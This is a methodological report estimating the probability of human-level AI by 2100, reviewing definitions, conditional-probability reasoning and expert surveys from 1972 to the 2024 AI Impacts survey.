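# How likely is human-level AI by 2100 if no global catastrophe intervenes? Expert surveys and other evidence

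## What the question asks

Human-level AI is the usual name for a machine that can do what people can do. Computer scientists have discussed it since Alan Turing's papers of 1950 and 1951. Researchers have polled one another about when it will arrive since the early 1970s, and their answers range from a few years to never.

This report asks how likely it is that human-level AI will exist by about 2100 if no global catastrophe halts the research first. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asked nearly the same question when writing about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that human-level AI might soon lead to AI far above that level. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* begins by arguing that digital intelligence has a significant probability of appearing "within a century" unless a global catastrophe or other disruption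 stops science. The chapter that grew out of the draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), opens by stating that humans may create human-level AI this century. The probability of that statement depends a good deal on its wording.

### What counts as human-level

Digital intelligence is human-level intelligence running on computers. Engineers might reach it through AI in the ordinary sense, by designing a program or training one on data, and the result need not resemble a brain. They might also reach it through whole brain emulation, scanning a particular brain in such detail that a computer simulation behaves as that brain would. Emulation requires very capable scanners and computers but less theoretical understanding. One reader commented on the *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* that people could reproduce a brain's function on a computer without understanding its detailed operation,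 much as a person can copy a recording without being able to read music. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about digital intelligence, rather than drugs or genes that might make people smarter, because a digital mind has advantages such as being easy to copy.

Fifteen years ago, specialists disagreed about which approach would produce human-level AI first. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected the first human-level machine to be a brain emulation or something very close to one, 12 expected a design that borrowed heavily from biology, and 12 expected something wholly artificial. Progress since then has come overwhelmingly from training AI. But a brain emulation that could do the work would still count as human-level AI under each of the main definitions, because they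 concern what a machine can do, not how it was built.

Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that require scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. The definition does not cover physical work, and the word "virtually" allows for a few gaps. Later, much larger surveys also use the abbreviation HLMI, but for something more demanding.

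Those later surveys are the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They use HLMI to mean *high-level* machine intelligence, as does the rest of this report. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". "Every task" includes wiring a house and nursing a patient as well as proving a theorem. The standard is also higher than parity with humans, since a robot surgeon that matched the best human at twice the price would not meet it. Two instructions make this standard easier to meet. Respondents were told to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, as with serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that nobody buys still counts.

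AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. Labor is fully automatable once someone could build machines for every occupation that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | What machines must be able to do | How well | Physical work | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machine intelligence (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Well enough to substitute for humans | Left out | No global catastrophe halts progress |
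| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | No major negative disruption to science |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | None |

One would expect HLMI and FAOL to arrive at about the same time. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one large task, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, makes this argument and calls the difference in researchers' answers surprising. In the most recent survey, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The answer for 2100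 therefore depends on the wording, since the FAOL date would make human-level AI by then only about as likely as not, while the HLMI date leaves another 58 years.

The question tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and this applies to FAOL too, so firms' slowness to take up new technology should not explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but this conflicts with the question's wording. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

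Some definitions are looser than any in the table. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. For those researchers, the probability by 2100 is 100%. The poll is small, but it shows how much the answer can depend on whether a definition requires "a wide range" of tasks or "every" task.

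Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 that forecasts of human-level AI rarely state precisely what level of capability they concern, which makes it hard to know what the surveys are evidence for. It gave examples of more precise questions. Someone interested in jobs might ask when machines could replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after a year of training and at the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask when a machine could match a worker at the 90th percentile after a month of training, regardless of cost. These events could be many years apart, and either could reasonably be called human-level AI.

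### The no-catastrophe condition

Sandberg and Bostrom began their question with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". AI Impacts told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The AI Impacts wording excludes more scenarios, since a long war between large powers, or a depression that emptied laboratories for twenty years, might well be a major negative disruption to science without being a global catastrophe.

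Neither wording settles every case. If governments agreed to ban advanced AI research and enforced the ban for decades, the rest of science would carry on, and the ban would hardly count as a catastrophe under the 2011 wording. But careful respondents could disagree about whether it was a "major negative disruption" to scientific activity.

Muehlhauser and Salamon ran into a similar difficulty. A note in their draft said that by disruptions they did not mean, for example, the science writer John Horgan's hypothesis that progress may soon stop because nothing is left to discover, which they thought unlikely. A reader replied that its likelihood didn't matter, and asked whether such a halt would count as a disruption and whether it would keep AI from arriving within the century. The condition rules out only outside events that disrupt research, so scientists could work undisturbed until 2100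 and still fail to build human-level AI. For this reason, the 2011 form let people answer "never" even when assuming no catastrophe.

A forecast under such an assumption is a *conditional* probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. The *unconditional* probability also allows for the assumption being false. Suppose a ferry sails on nine days out of ten, storms keep it in harbour on the tenth, and it arrives on time on eight of the nine days it sails. Its chance of arriving on time is eight in nine, or about 89%, given that it sails, but eight in ten overall.

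A researcher who thinks a ruinous nuclear war is quite likely this century can still consistently put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at 95% if no global catastrophe intervenes. Two people who agree on that 95% may disagree sharply about whether human-level AI will actually exist in 2100, because only one of them expects a catastrophe. The gap between the conditional and unconditional probabilities depends on how likely a catastrophe is to come first.

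The distinction matters for the surveys because AI Impacts attached its instruction about disruption only to the HLMI question. Strictly, then, only the HLMI figures answer a question that assumes no catastrophe. People who answered about FAOL could allow for wars and collapses or ignore them, and nobody knows which they did. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the gap between the two sets of dates. Another possible reason they give is that the FAOL respondents first had to estimate when machines could do particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

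### From a median date to a probability by 2100

Forecasts of human-level AI are usually reported to the public as a single year, the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the chance is 50%. A median date before 2100 implies only that the forecaster's probability by 2100 is at least 50%. That probability could be 55% or 99%.

A forecast can put the median arrival date of advanced AI decades before 2100 and still leave a substantial chance that it will not arrive by then. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AI able to automate most of scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The forty years after the median date therefore add only about 17 percentage points. The group forecast for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also flattens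 out. Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. This leaves more than one chance in five that HLMI will not have arrived by 2100, even though the median is 53 years earlier. Adamczewski advises against ever reporting the 50% year alone and recommends giving at least two points so that readers can see the spread.

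Those points lie on a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve never falls, since an event that has happened by 2060 has also happened by 2061. In the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents get fixed-probabilities questions, which give probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and ask for the corresponding years. The other half get fixed-years questions, which give three dates and ask for the probabilities. Each person supplies only three points, and the analyst has to fill in the rest of the curve.

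Take an invented respondent who gives a 10% chance by 2040, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2120. Nobody asked about 2100, but the answers already confine it to somewhere between 50% and 90%, because the curve cannot fall. The simplest way to narrow this down is to draw a straight line between the two neighbouring points. The year 2100 lies 40 years into the 60-year stretch from 2060 to 2120, and over that stretch the probability climbs by 40 points:

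50% + 40% × (40 ÷ 60) ≈ 77%

The straight line is an assumption that affects the result. It adds about two-thirds of a percentage point of probability each year. That fixed amount is a growing share of the shrinking probability that success hasn't happened yet, so the chance of success in the next year, given none so far, keeps rising. This chance, called the hazard rate, goes from about 1.3% a year in 2060 to about 6% just before 2120. A constant hazard rate would have to be about 2.6% a year to fit the same two answers, and it would put the probability by 2100 at 83%, six points higher than the straight line does. The respondent's answers don't favour either figure, so the six-point gap is a fair indication of how much precision to expect from this kind of estimate.

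AI Impacts fills the gaps differently. It fits a gamma distribution, a standard smooth curve, to each person's three answers and then averages the curves across respondents. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not the third. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three and found that the group result hardly changed.

A larger worry is that the fixed-years questions in 2023 did not ask about dates as late as 2100. The HLMI questions asked about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which only reaches 2063, and the FAOL questions stopped at 50 years, or 2073. For these respondents, the published curve's probability for 2100 is extrapolated from answers about earlier dates and depends on the shape of the fitted distribution.

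The time left until 2100 has also shrunk. In the early polls, around 2010, "within a century" meant by about 2110, while 2100 is now only 74 years away. On the invented respondent's straight line, the decade from 2100 to 2110 adds almost 7 points. Comparisons between old forecasts for "a century" and new ones for "this century" need to allow for that difference.

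## Small polls of specialists, 1972 to 2013

When Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in 2012 that humans may create human-level AI this century, nobody had yet surveyed published AI researchers about it on a large scale. A few small polls existed, and most were taken at conferences on human-level AI or closely related topics. In two of them, from 2009 and 2011, respondents gave the dates by which they thought human-level AI would reach several levels of probability, so we can estimate how likely they thought it was by 2100.

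### The AGI-09 conference, 2009

AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build artificial general intelligence, took place in Washington DC in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports how 21 of the participants answered a questionnaire. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Eight were researchers at independent institutes, information technology organisations and large corporations, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), a journal article by the same team, gives a fuller account. The team adapted the questionnaire from earlier ones that asked specialists for probabilities, chiefly one on how airborne particles affect the climate.

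The questions concerned four milestones: passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a person; solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is eight or nine; doing science worthy of a Nobel prize; and going beyond human ability altogether. Participants gave a best guess for each, and also the years that matched confidence levels of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they probably took "best guess" to mean a 50% chance, though one of the 21 seems to have understood it differently. Sandberg and Bostrom list these medians:

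| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Third-grade ability | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

None of these milestones is quite human-level AI. Third-grade work is far less than an adult can do, and AI reached that milestone ahead of its median date. The difficulty of the Turing test depends on how long it lasts. According to AI Impacts, some participants asked about this, and the researchers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might bluff its way through five minutes. Nobel-quality science comes closest to Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, though a machine could excel at chemistry and still be very bad at running a meeting. If Nobel-quality science stands in for human-level AI, the median 90% date is 2100. For the Turing test, it is 2075.

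The participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before any of the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine passing for human would have to hide its superior abilities. Another thought the test required the same kinds of intelligence as Nobel-quality science, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. Someone else pointed out that better language processing might get a program through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grader.

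One of the 21 later discussed the results in a blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). The blogger found it odd that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years while only 38% expected third-grade ability in the same period. That is a difference of one person. But the disagreement about the order of the milestones is a problem for anyone who wants a single date. If specialists can't agree whether passing for human is harder than doing Nobel-quality work, a median date for either one combines different views of what is difficult.

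The researchers also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year, though a typing error made the figure $1 billion in some questions. AI Impacts reports that the answers moved by only a few years. Several participants thought that so much money would slow the field down, because scholars would spend their time on fundraising and administration, and one feared that it would corrupt the field and silence dissent. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Others recalled well-funded efforts that had failed after betting on one approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Goertzel and colleagues remark that the participants were the people who would have received the money, so their doubts were probably sincere.

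Goertzel and colleagues describe the questions at some length and AI Impacts lists them, but neither mentions an instruction to set aside wars or other catastrophes. The AGI-09 dates are therefore best read as unconditional, although some participants may have assumed no catastrophe would occur. If participants did allow for catastrophes, their probability of human-level AI without one would be higher than the table implies.

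### The Oxford conference, 2011

Sandberg and Bostrom handed out paper forms at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. They got 35 back, a response rate of about 41% by their estimate. Six of the respondents worked in philosophy, eight in computer science or engineering and eight in AI or robotics. The rest came from other fields, including neuroscience, literature and business. On average, respondents rated their earlier thinking about the subject as close to "minor research focus / sustained study".

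Unlike the AGI-09 participants, they had an explicit instruction to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. They gave these years for human-level machine intelligence:

| Chance | Earliest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

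The table leaves out the answer "never". Two people's answers implied that machines would never reach human level. Three more implied that the probability would level off between 50% and 90%, so they had no 90% date to give.

The medians are 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Linear interpolation between them gives 70% by 2100, and a constant hazard rate gives 78%. Either would do as a rough estimate if both medians came from the same person, but they may come from different people.

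An example with three hypothetical respondents shows how a line through median dates can mislead. Ann gives a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2060, Ben gives 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2300, and Carol gives 50% by 2090 and 90% by 2150. The median dates are 2050 and 2150, as in Oxford. A straight line through each person's two answers puts the probability by 2100 above 90% for Ann, at 58% for Ben and at 57% for Carol. The median probability by 2100 is therefore 58%, but the line through the median dates gives 70%. The two figures differ because the median date is Ben's at the 50% level and Carol's at the 90% level, so the line combines answers from two different people.

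Some conclusions about 2100 don't require drawing a line. Three-quarters of the people who gave a 50% date put it at 2080 or earlier. That is about 25 of the 35 respondents, even when the two who thought human-level AI impossible are counted among the 35. A quarter of those who gave a 90% date put it at 2100 or earlier, which is seven or eight people, a little over a fifth of the 35. So the median respondent's probability for 2100 was at least 50% and below 90%. The 70% figure is a reasonable guess mainly because it is in the middle of that range.

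The missing answers probably make the estimate for 2100 slightly too high. Sandberg and Bostrom's wording suggests that their medians cover only the 30 people who gave a date for every probability level. Counting the other five as later than any date moves the middle of the 90% answers from between the 15th and 16th person to the 18th. The 90% median would then be 2150 or later, and a later date would lower the straight-line estimate for 2100.

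Sandberg and Bostrom called their respondents "somewhat more pessimistic" than those at AGI-09, especially about the 90% date, which was 50 years later than AGI-09's date for Nobel-quality science and 75 years later than its date for the Turing test. The no-catastrophe condition can't explain this, since it should have made the dates earlier. The definition may explain some of it, because the Oxford respondents had to imagine a machine able to do virtually every cognitive task. The audience probably mattered too, since it included philosophers and people from outside computing. Sandberg and Bostrom found no strong link between respondents' formal backgrounds and their views, but with groups of six or eight people, only a very large difference would have shown up.

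Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years, and the answers varied widely. They included rat-level intelligence, a whole brain emulation of a monkey, a win in an Oxford Union-style debate, a machine as good at AI research as a human, and toddler-level AI. One respondent thought the milestone had already been reached.

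Another question on the form was whether IBM's Watson system would beat human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in an upcoming match. The respondents' median probability that it would win was 64.5%, and individual answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Watson won, but one result is not enough to judge anyone's forecasting.

### Michie, AI@50, Klein and Kruel

The earliest poll is from 1972. Donald Michie, of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence, published it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), a survey of the field. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Michie gave almost no details of the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll himself.

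He also printed the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read the numbers off it: none for 5 years, 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50. They label these as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people. On that reading, 29% expected adult-level AI by 1992, 31% picked 50 years (2022), and 40% expected it later. The last group could have had any date after 2022 in mind, so the poll can't give a figure for 2100.

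Michie's poll is more useful as a check on the idea that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. But the respondents seem to have had only five options, so people who thought 35 years might have ticked 50. They were also answering at a low point for the field. Müller and Bostrom note that *What Computers Can't Do*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and the Lighthill report, an influential survey of AI published by the Science Research Council in London, came out in 1972 and 1973. Michie thought there was no objective way yet to predict progress, and that one could only "record samples of subjective opinion".

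The most sceptical answers came from the AI@50 conference, held at Dartmouth College in 2006 to mark the anniversary of the 1956 workshop there that launched AI as a field. Participants voted on multiple-choice questions. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Müller, who had taken part, later obtained them with Bostrom. On one question, 123 participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 23 chose 50 years or less, 50 chose more than 50 years, and 50 chose "never".

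Those counts put the share of voters who expected success by 2100 between 19% and 59%. The share is 19% if everyone who chose "more than 50 years" meant a date after 2100, and 59% if they all meant the second half of this century. Even the higher figure is far below what the AGI-09 answers would suggest.

The question was peculiar, however. It echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, according to which "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Someone could expect machines to do all of our work one day and still doubt that they will simulate *every* aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters took the question to include consciousness.

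Two other votes on the same day support that suggestion. When asked how soon people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought, 19 of 89 voters (21%) chose "never". When asked the same about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, 15 of 110 (14%) did. Unless nearly everyone who skipped those votes was a sceptic, many voters thought that people would come to understand the brain well enough to simulate thought, but that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence.

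Accounts also differ on who voted. Müller and Bostrom describe an audience with many prominent AI researchers, including all the living participants of the 1956 workshop, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians. Muehlhauser thought many of the voters were probably college students.

In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein ran an informal online poll with one question: "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 answers, by far the most of any poll from this period, and about half gave a date before 2050. The wording implies that AI will surpass human intelligence at some point. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe them as mostly AI optimists. The large number of answers doesn't make the sample more representative, since more people recruited the same way would probably have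 answered similarly.

Technology experts outside AI tended to expect human-level AI later. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists a 2005 survey of 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. Few of them worked in AI, and the group's median date for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

Between 2011 and about 2012, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in and around AI. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), he asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The wording varied a little between interviews. Twenty people gave all three dates, and their medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

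These dates are early, but Kruel's question also favored early answers. His definition covers only technical work and allows uneven skill across it. He also had people assume "beneficial political and economic development" as well as no global catastrophe, which rules out many more futures than Sandberg and Bostrom did, including a long depression or a hostile government. The medians exclude the other 17 interviewees because they didn't give a full set of dates, and some of them may have held back because they doubted that dates made sense.

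### Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012 to 2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample than any of these polls had. They sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. The first two were participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom were critical of claims of easy progress, and participants in the AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The other two were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The Greek members got the request through their mailing list, while everyone else got a unique link by email, followed by two reminders.

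They avoided terms such as "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" because they thought these put some respondents off. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence", for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is much easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI, since a machine could fail at a large minority of professions and cost more than a human worker and still qualify. They wrote that, in hindsight, they should have said whether "most" meant most professions on a list or the ones most people work in. One expert objected to not knowing what a typical human is, but they persuaded that person to answer.

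The question gave respondents the same instruction about disruption to science that AI Impacts later used. For each probability level, they could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
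| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Every group's median 90% date falls before 2100, so the typical respondent in 2013 seems to have been at least 90% confident of human-level AI this century if nothing major disrupted science.

That reading needs some correction, because Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Of the 170 respondents, 28, or about a sixth, answered "never" for a 90% chance, while only 7 did so for a 50% chance. If the medians also leave these answers out, the 90% median of 2075 describes only the 142 who gave a date. In that case about 71 people, or 42% of the full sample, expected a 90% chance by 2075, though some of the others presumably expected it by 2100. Including the "never" answers hardly changes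 the 50% date.

The pooled results are also weighted towards people from the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the medians of the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050. The average of the four groups' medians is about 2047. Counting each reply once would not quite fix the imbalance either, because some people belonged to more than one group and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each.

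The groups differ more clearly on other questions. Asked which kinds of research might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group's median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching that level was 90%, compared with 50% for the most-cited authors. Their 90% dates for high-level machine intelligence are only five years apart, 2065 and 2070. Opinions vary much more within each group. The standard deviation of the 50% date was 110 years or more in every group because a few people named years centuries away. Those answers also raise the overall average for the 50% date to 2081, 41 years after the median.

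Some of the answers also seem to contradict each other. In the list of research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That should mean that high-level machine intelligence will never come, but only 7 people ticked "never" for a 50% chance, and only 2 for a 10% chance. Unless the published table contains a mistake, more than 20 people ticked "No method" and also named a year by which such a machine was as likely as not to exist. They may have misread the item or rushed through the form, which was described as taking "a few minutes".

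### How much self-selected audiences can show

The respondents had chosen to attend a particular meeting or belonged to some other group, and then chose to answer, so none of these polls used a random sample of AI researchers.

AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to be optimistic. Those who think the goal is close are more likely to take up the work, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. The AGI-09 blogger showed such optimism in 2010, writing that a well-designed programme costing two to four billion dollars "almost certainly could succeed in ten years". But AI Impacts also says that people who work on general intelligence probably know more about it than anyone else. Leaving them out would therefore remove much of the knowledge as well as the bias.

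The most-cited authors are the best test of how much this matters, because no conference on AGI brought them together, and Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of them did not know who was asking. Their 50% date was ten years later than the AGI group's, and their 90% date was five years later. This suggests that enthusiasm for AGI moved the early dates by about a decade but did not create the belief that human-level AI would probably arrive this century. But only 29 of the 100 replied, so the claim that leading AI researchers in 2013 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050 rests on 14 or 15 people who named that year or an earlier one.

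Sceptics may have been less willing to reply. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused, and told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". To find out whether he was typical, they randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 of the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The one from Thessaloniki gave a date for a 90% chance that was more than a century later than that group's median, while the two from the most-cited group gave dates for a 50% chance that were, on average, 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but added that three people were far too few to settle it. The 25 who still did not take part may have been more sceptical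 than the three who did.

At the 2011 Oxford conference, about 25 of the 35 respondents gave human-level machine intelligence at least even odds by 2080, but about 50 people didn't answer. The share among all 85 would be about 29% if all 50 disagreed and 88% if they all agreed. The true share was surely nearer the middle, but the data don't show where. This range covers only the people at the conference, not specialists elsewhere.

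Agreement between the polls is also weaker evidence than one would expect. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their findings broadly agreed with AI@50 and Klein, because all three suggested that significant numbers of informed people thought AGI likely around the middle of the century. That is a generous description of AI@50, where 81% of voters chose more than 50 years or never. The polls that do agree drew partly on the same people. Müller and Bostrom mention "significant overlap" between the AGI-09 participants and the Oxford audience of 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that some of their 35 respondents had come in visiting groups whose members probably thought alike, so the poll contains fewer than 35 independent opinions.

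AI@50's audience might be more representative than the others. People went to Dartmouth to celebrate the field, and voting on its future was part of the programme, so interest in human-level AI had less influence on who attended. Its 41% "never" is not a reliable measure of AI researchers' opinion, because of the question's wording and the students in the audience. But the two or three sceptics in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey and the seven in Müller and Bostrom's are probably too few to be representative, and the figures of about 90% for 2100 from the AGI conferences are probably higher than AI researchers in general would have given at the time.

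The pollsters made only modest claims about their results. Goertzel and colleagues thought their poll proved nothing about the future, but did show that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner". A small, self-selected sample is enough to show that. Sandberg and Bostrom called their poll informal and wanted readers to take it "with a large grain of salt". Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make well-founded predictions. When they invited the most-cited authors, they also told them that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered.

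## Large surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom invited the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 29 responded. AI Impacts surveys far more researchers for ESPAI. It emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they work on, rather than recruiting at meetings about human-level AI.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded.

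The invitation describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics of the method, explains that the team keeps the description vague so that people with strong views on AI risk are no more likely to respond than anyone else. Recipients can still guess the focus, since the email links to earlier waves of the survey and names some of the team's institutions. Payment probably does more to bring in people who don't care about the subject. In a pilot in October 2023, the team offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and another group nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone. Recipients also got an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

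The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, and software assigned most questions at random to a fraction of the respondents. In 2023, Grace and colleagues analysed 1,714 people's answers about HLMI and 774 people's answers about FAOL. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should hold similar opinions, so the gap of decades between their forecasts must come from the questions. Respondents were also randomly given either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions, which matters because the fixed-years form has produced later dates in every wave that Grace and colleagues compared.

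Grace and colleagues dropped roughly 1,350 of the 17,793 answers about dates in their 2023 survey, or about 8%, mostly because they were incomplete or logically impossible. About 200 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because a machine can't be less likely to have been invented by 2073 than by 2043. Others typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, and the team converted those. It kept the answer "never", entering it as 100 million years from now.

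Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. This supports Grace and colleagues' argument that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the dates are quick guesses by people whose expertise is in something else.

### The four waves

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2016 | June to August 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
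| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | – |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| HLMI, 90% chance | – | 2288 | 2186 | – |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

A dash means that neither of the two sources comparing the survey waves, AI Impacts' list of timeline surveys and Portfolio's article on the 2024 results, gives that date. All the dates come from pooled curves, which average the individual respondents' curves.

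Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved only slightly earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first put the 2022 date at 2059, and the later paper put it at 2060. The wait was about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The date for FAOL moved later, from 2136 to 2164. If researchers had changed their minds about how fast AI was advancing, both dates would probably have moved in the same direction.

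Fourteen months after the 2022 wave, the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Between the two waves, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and two widely publicised open letters had warned of the dangers of AI. Grace and colleagues checked whether the change could be due to chance in sampling. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities questions, a shift this large in the HLMI date would have occurred about once in ten thousand samples if opinion had not changed. The four new venues did not account for the shift either, since the respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

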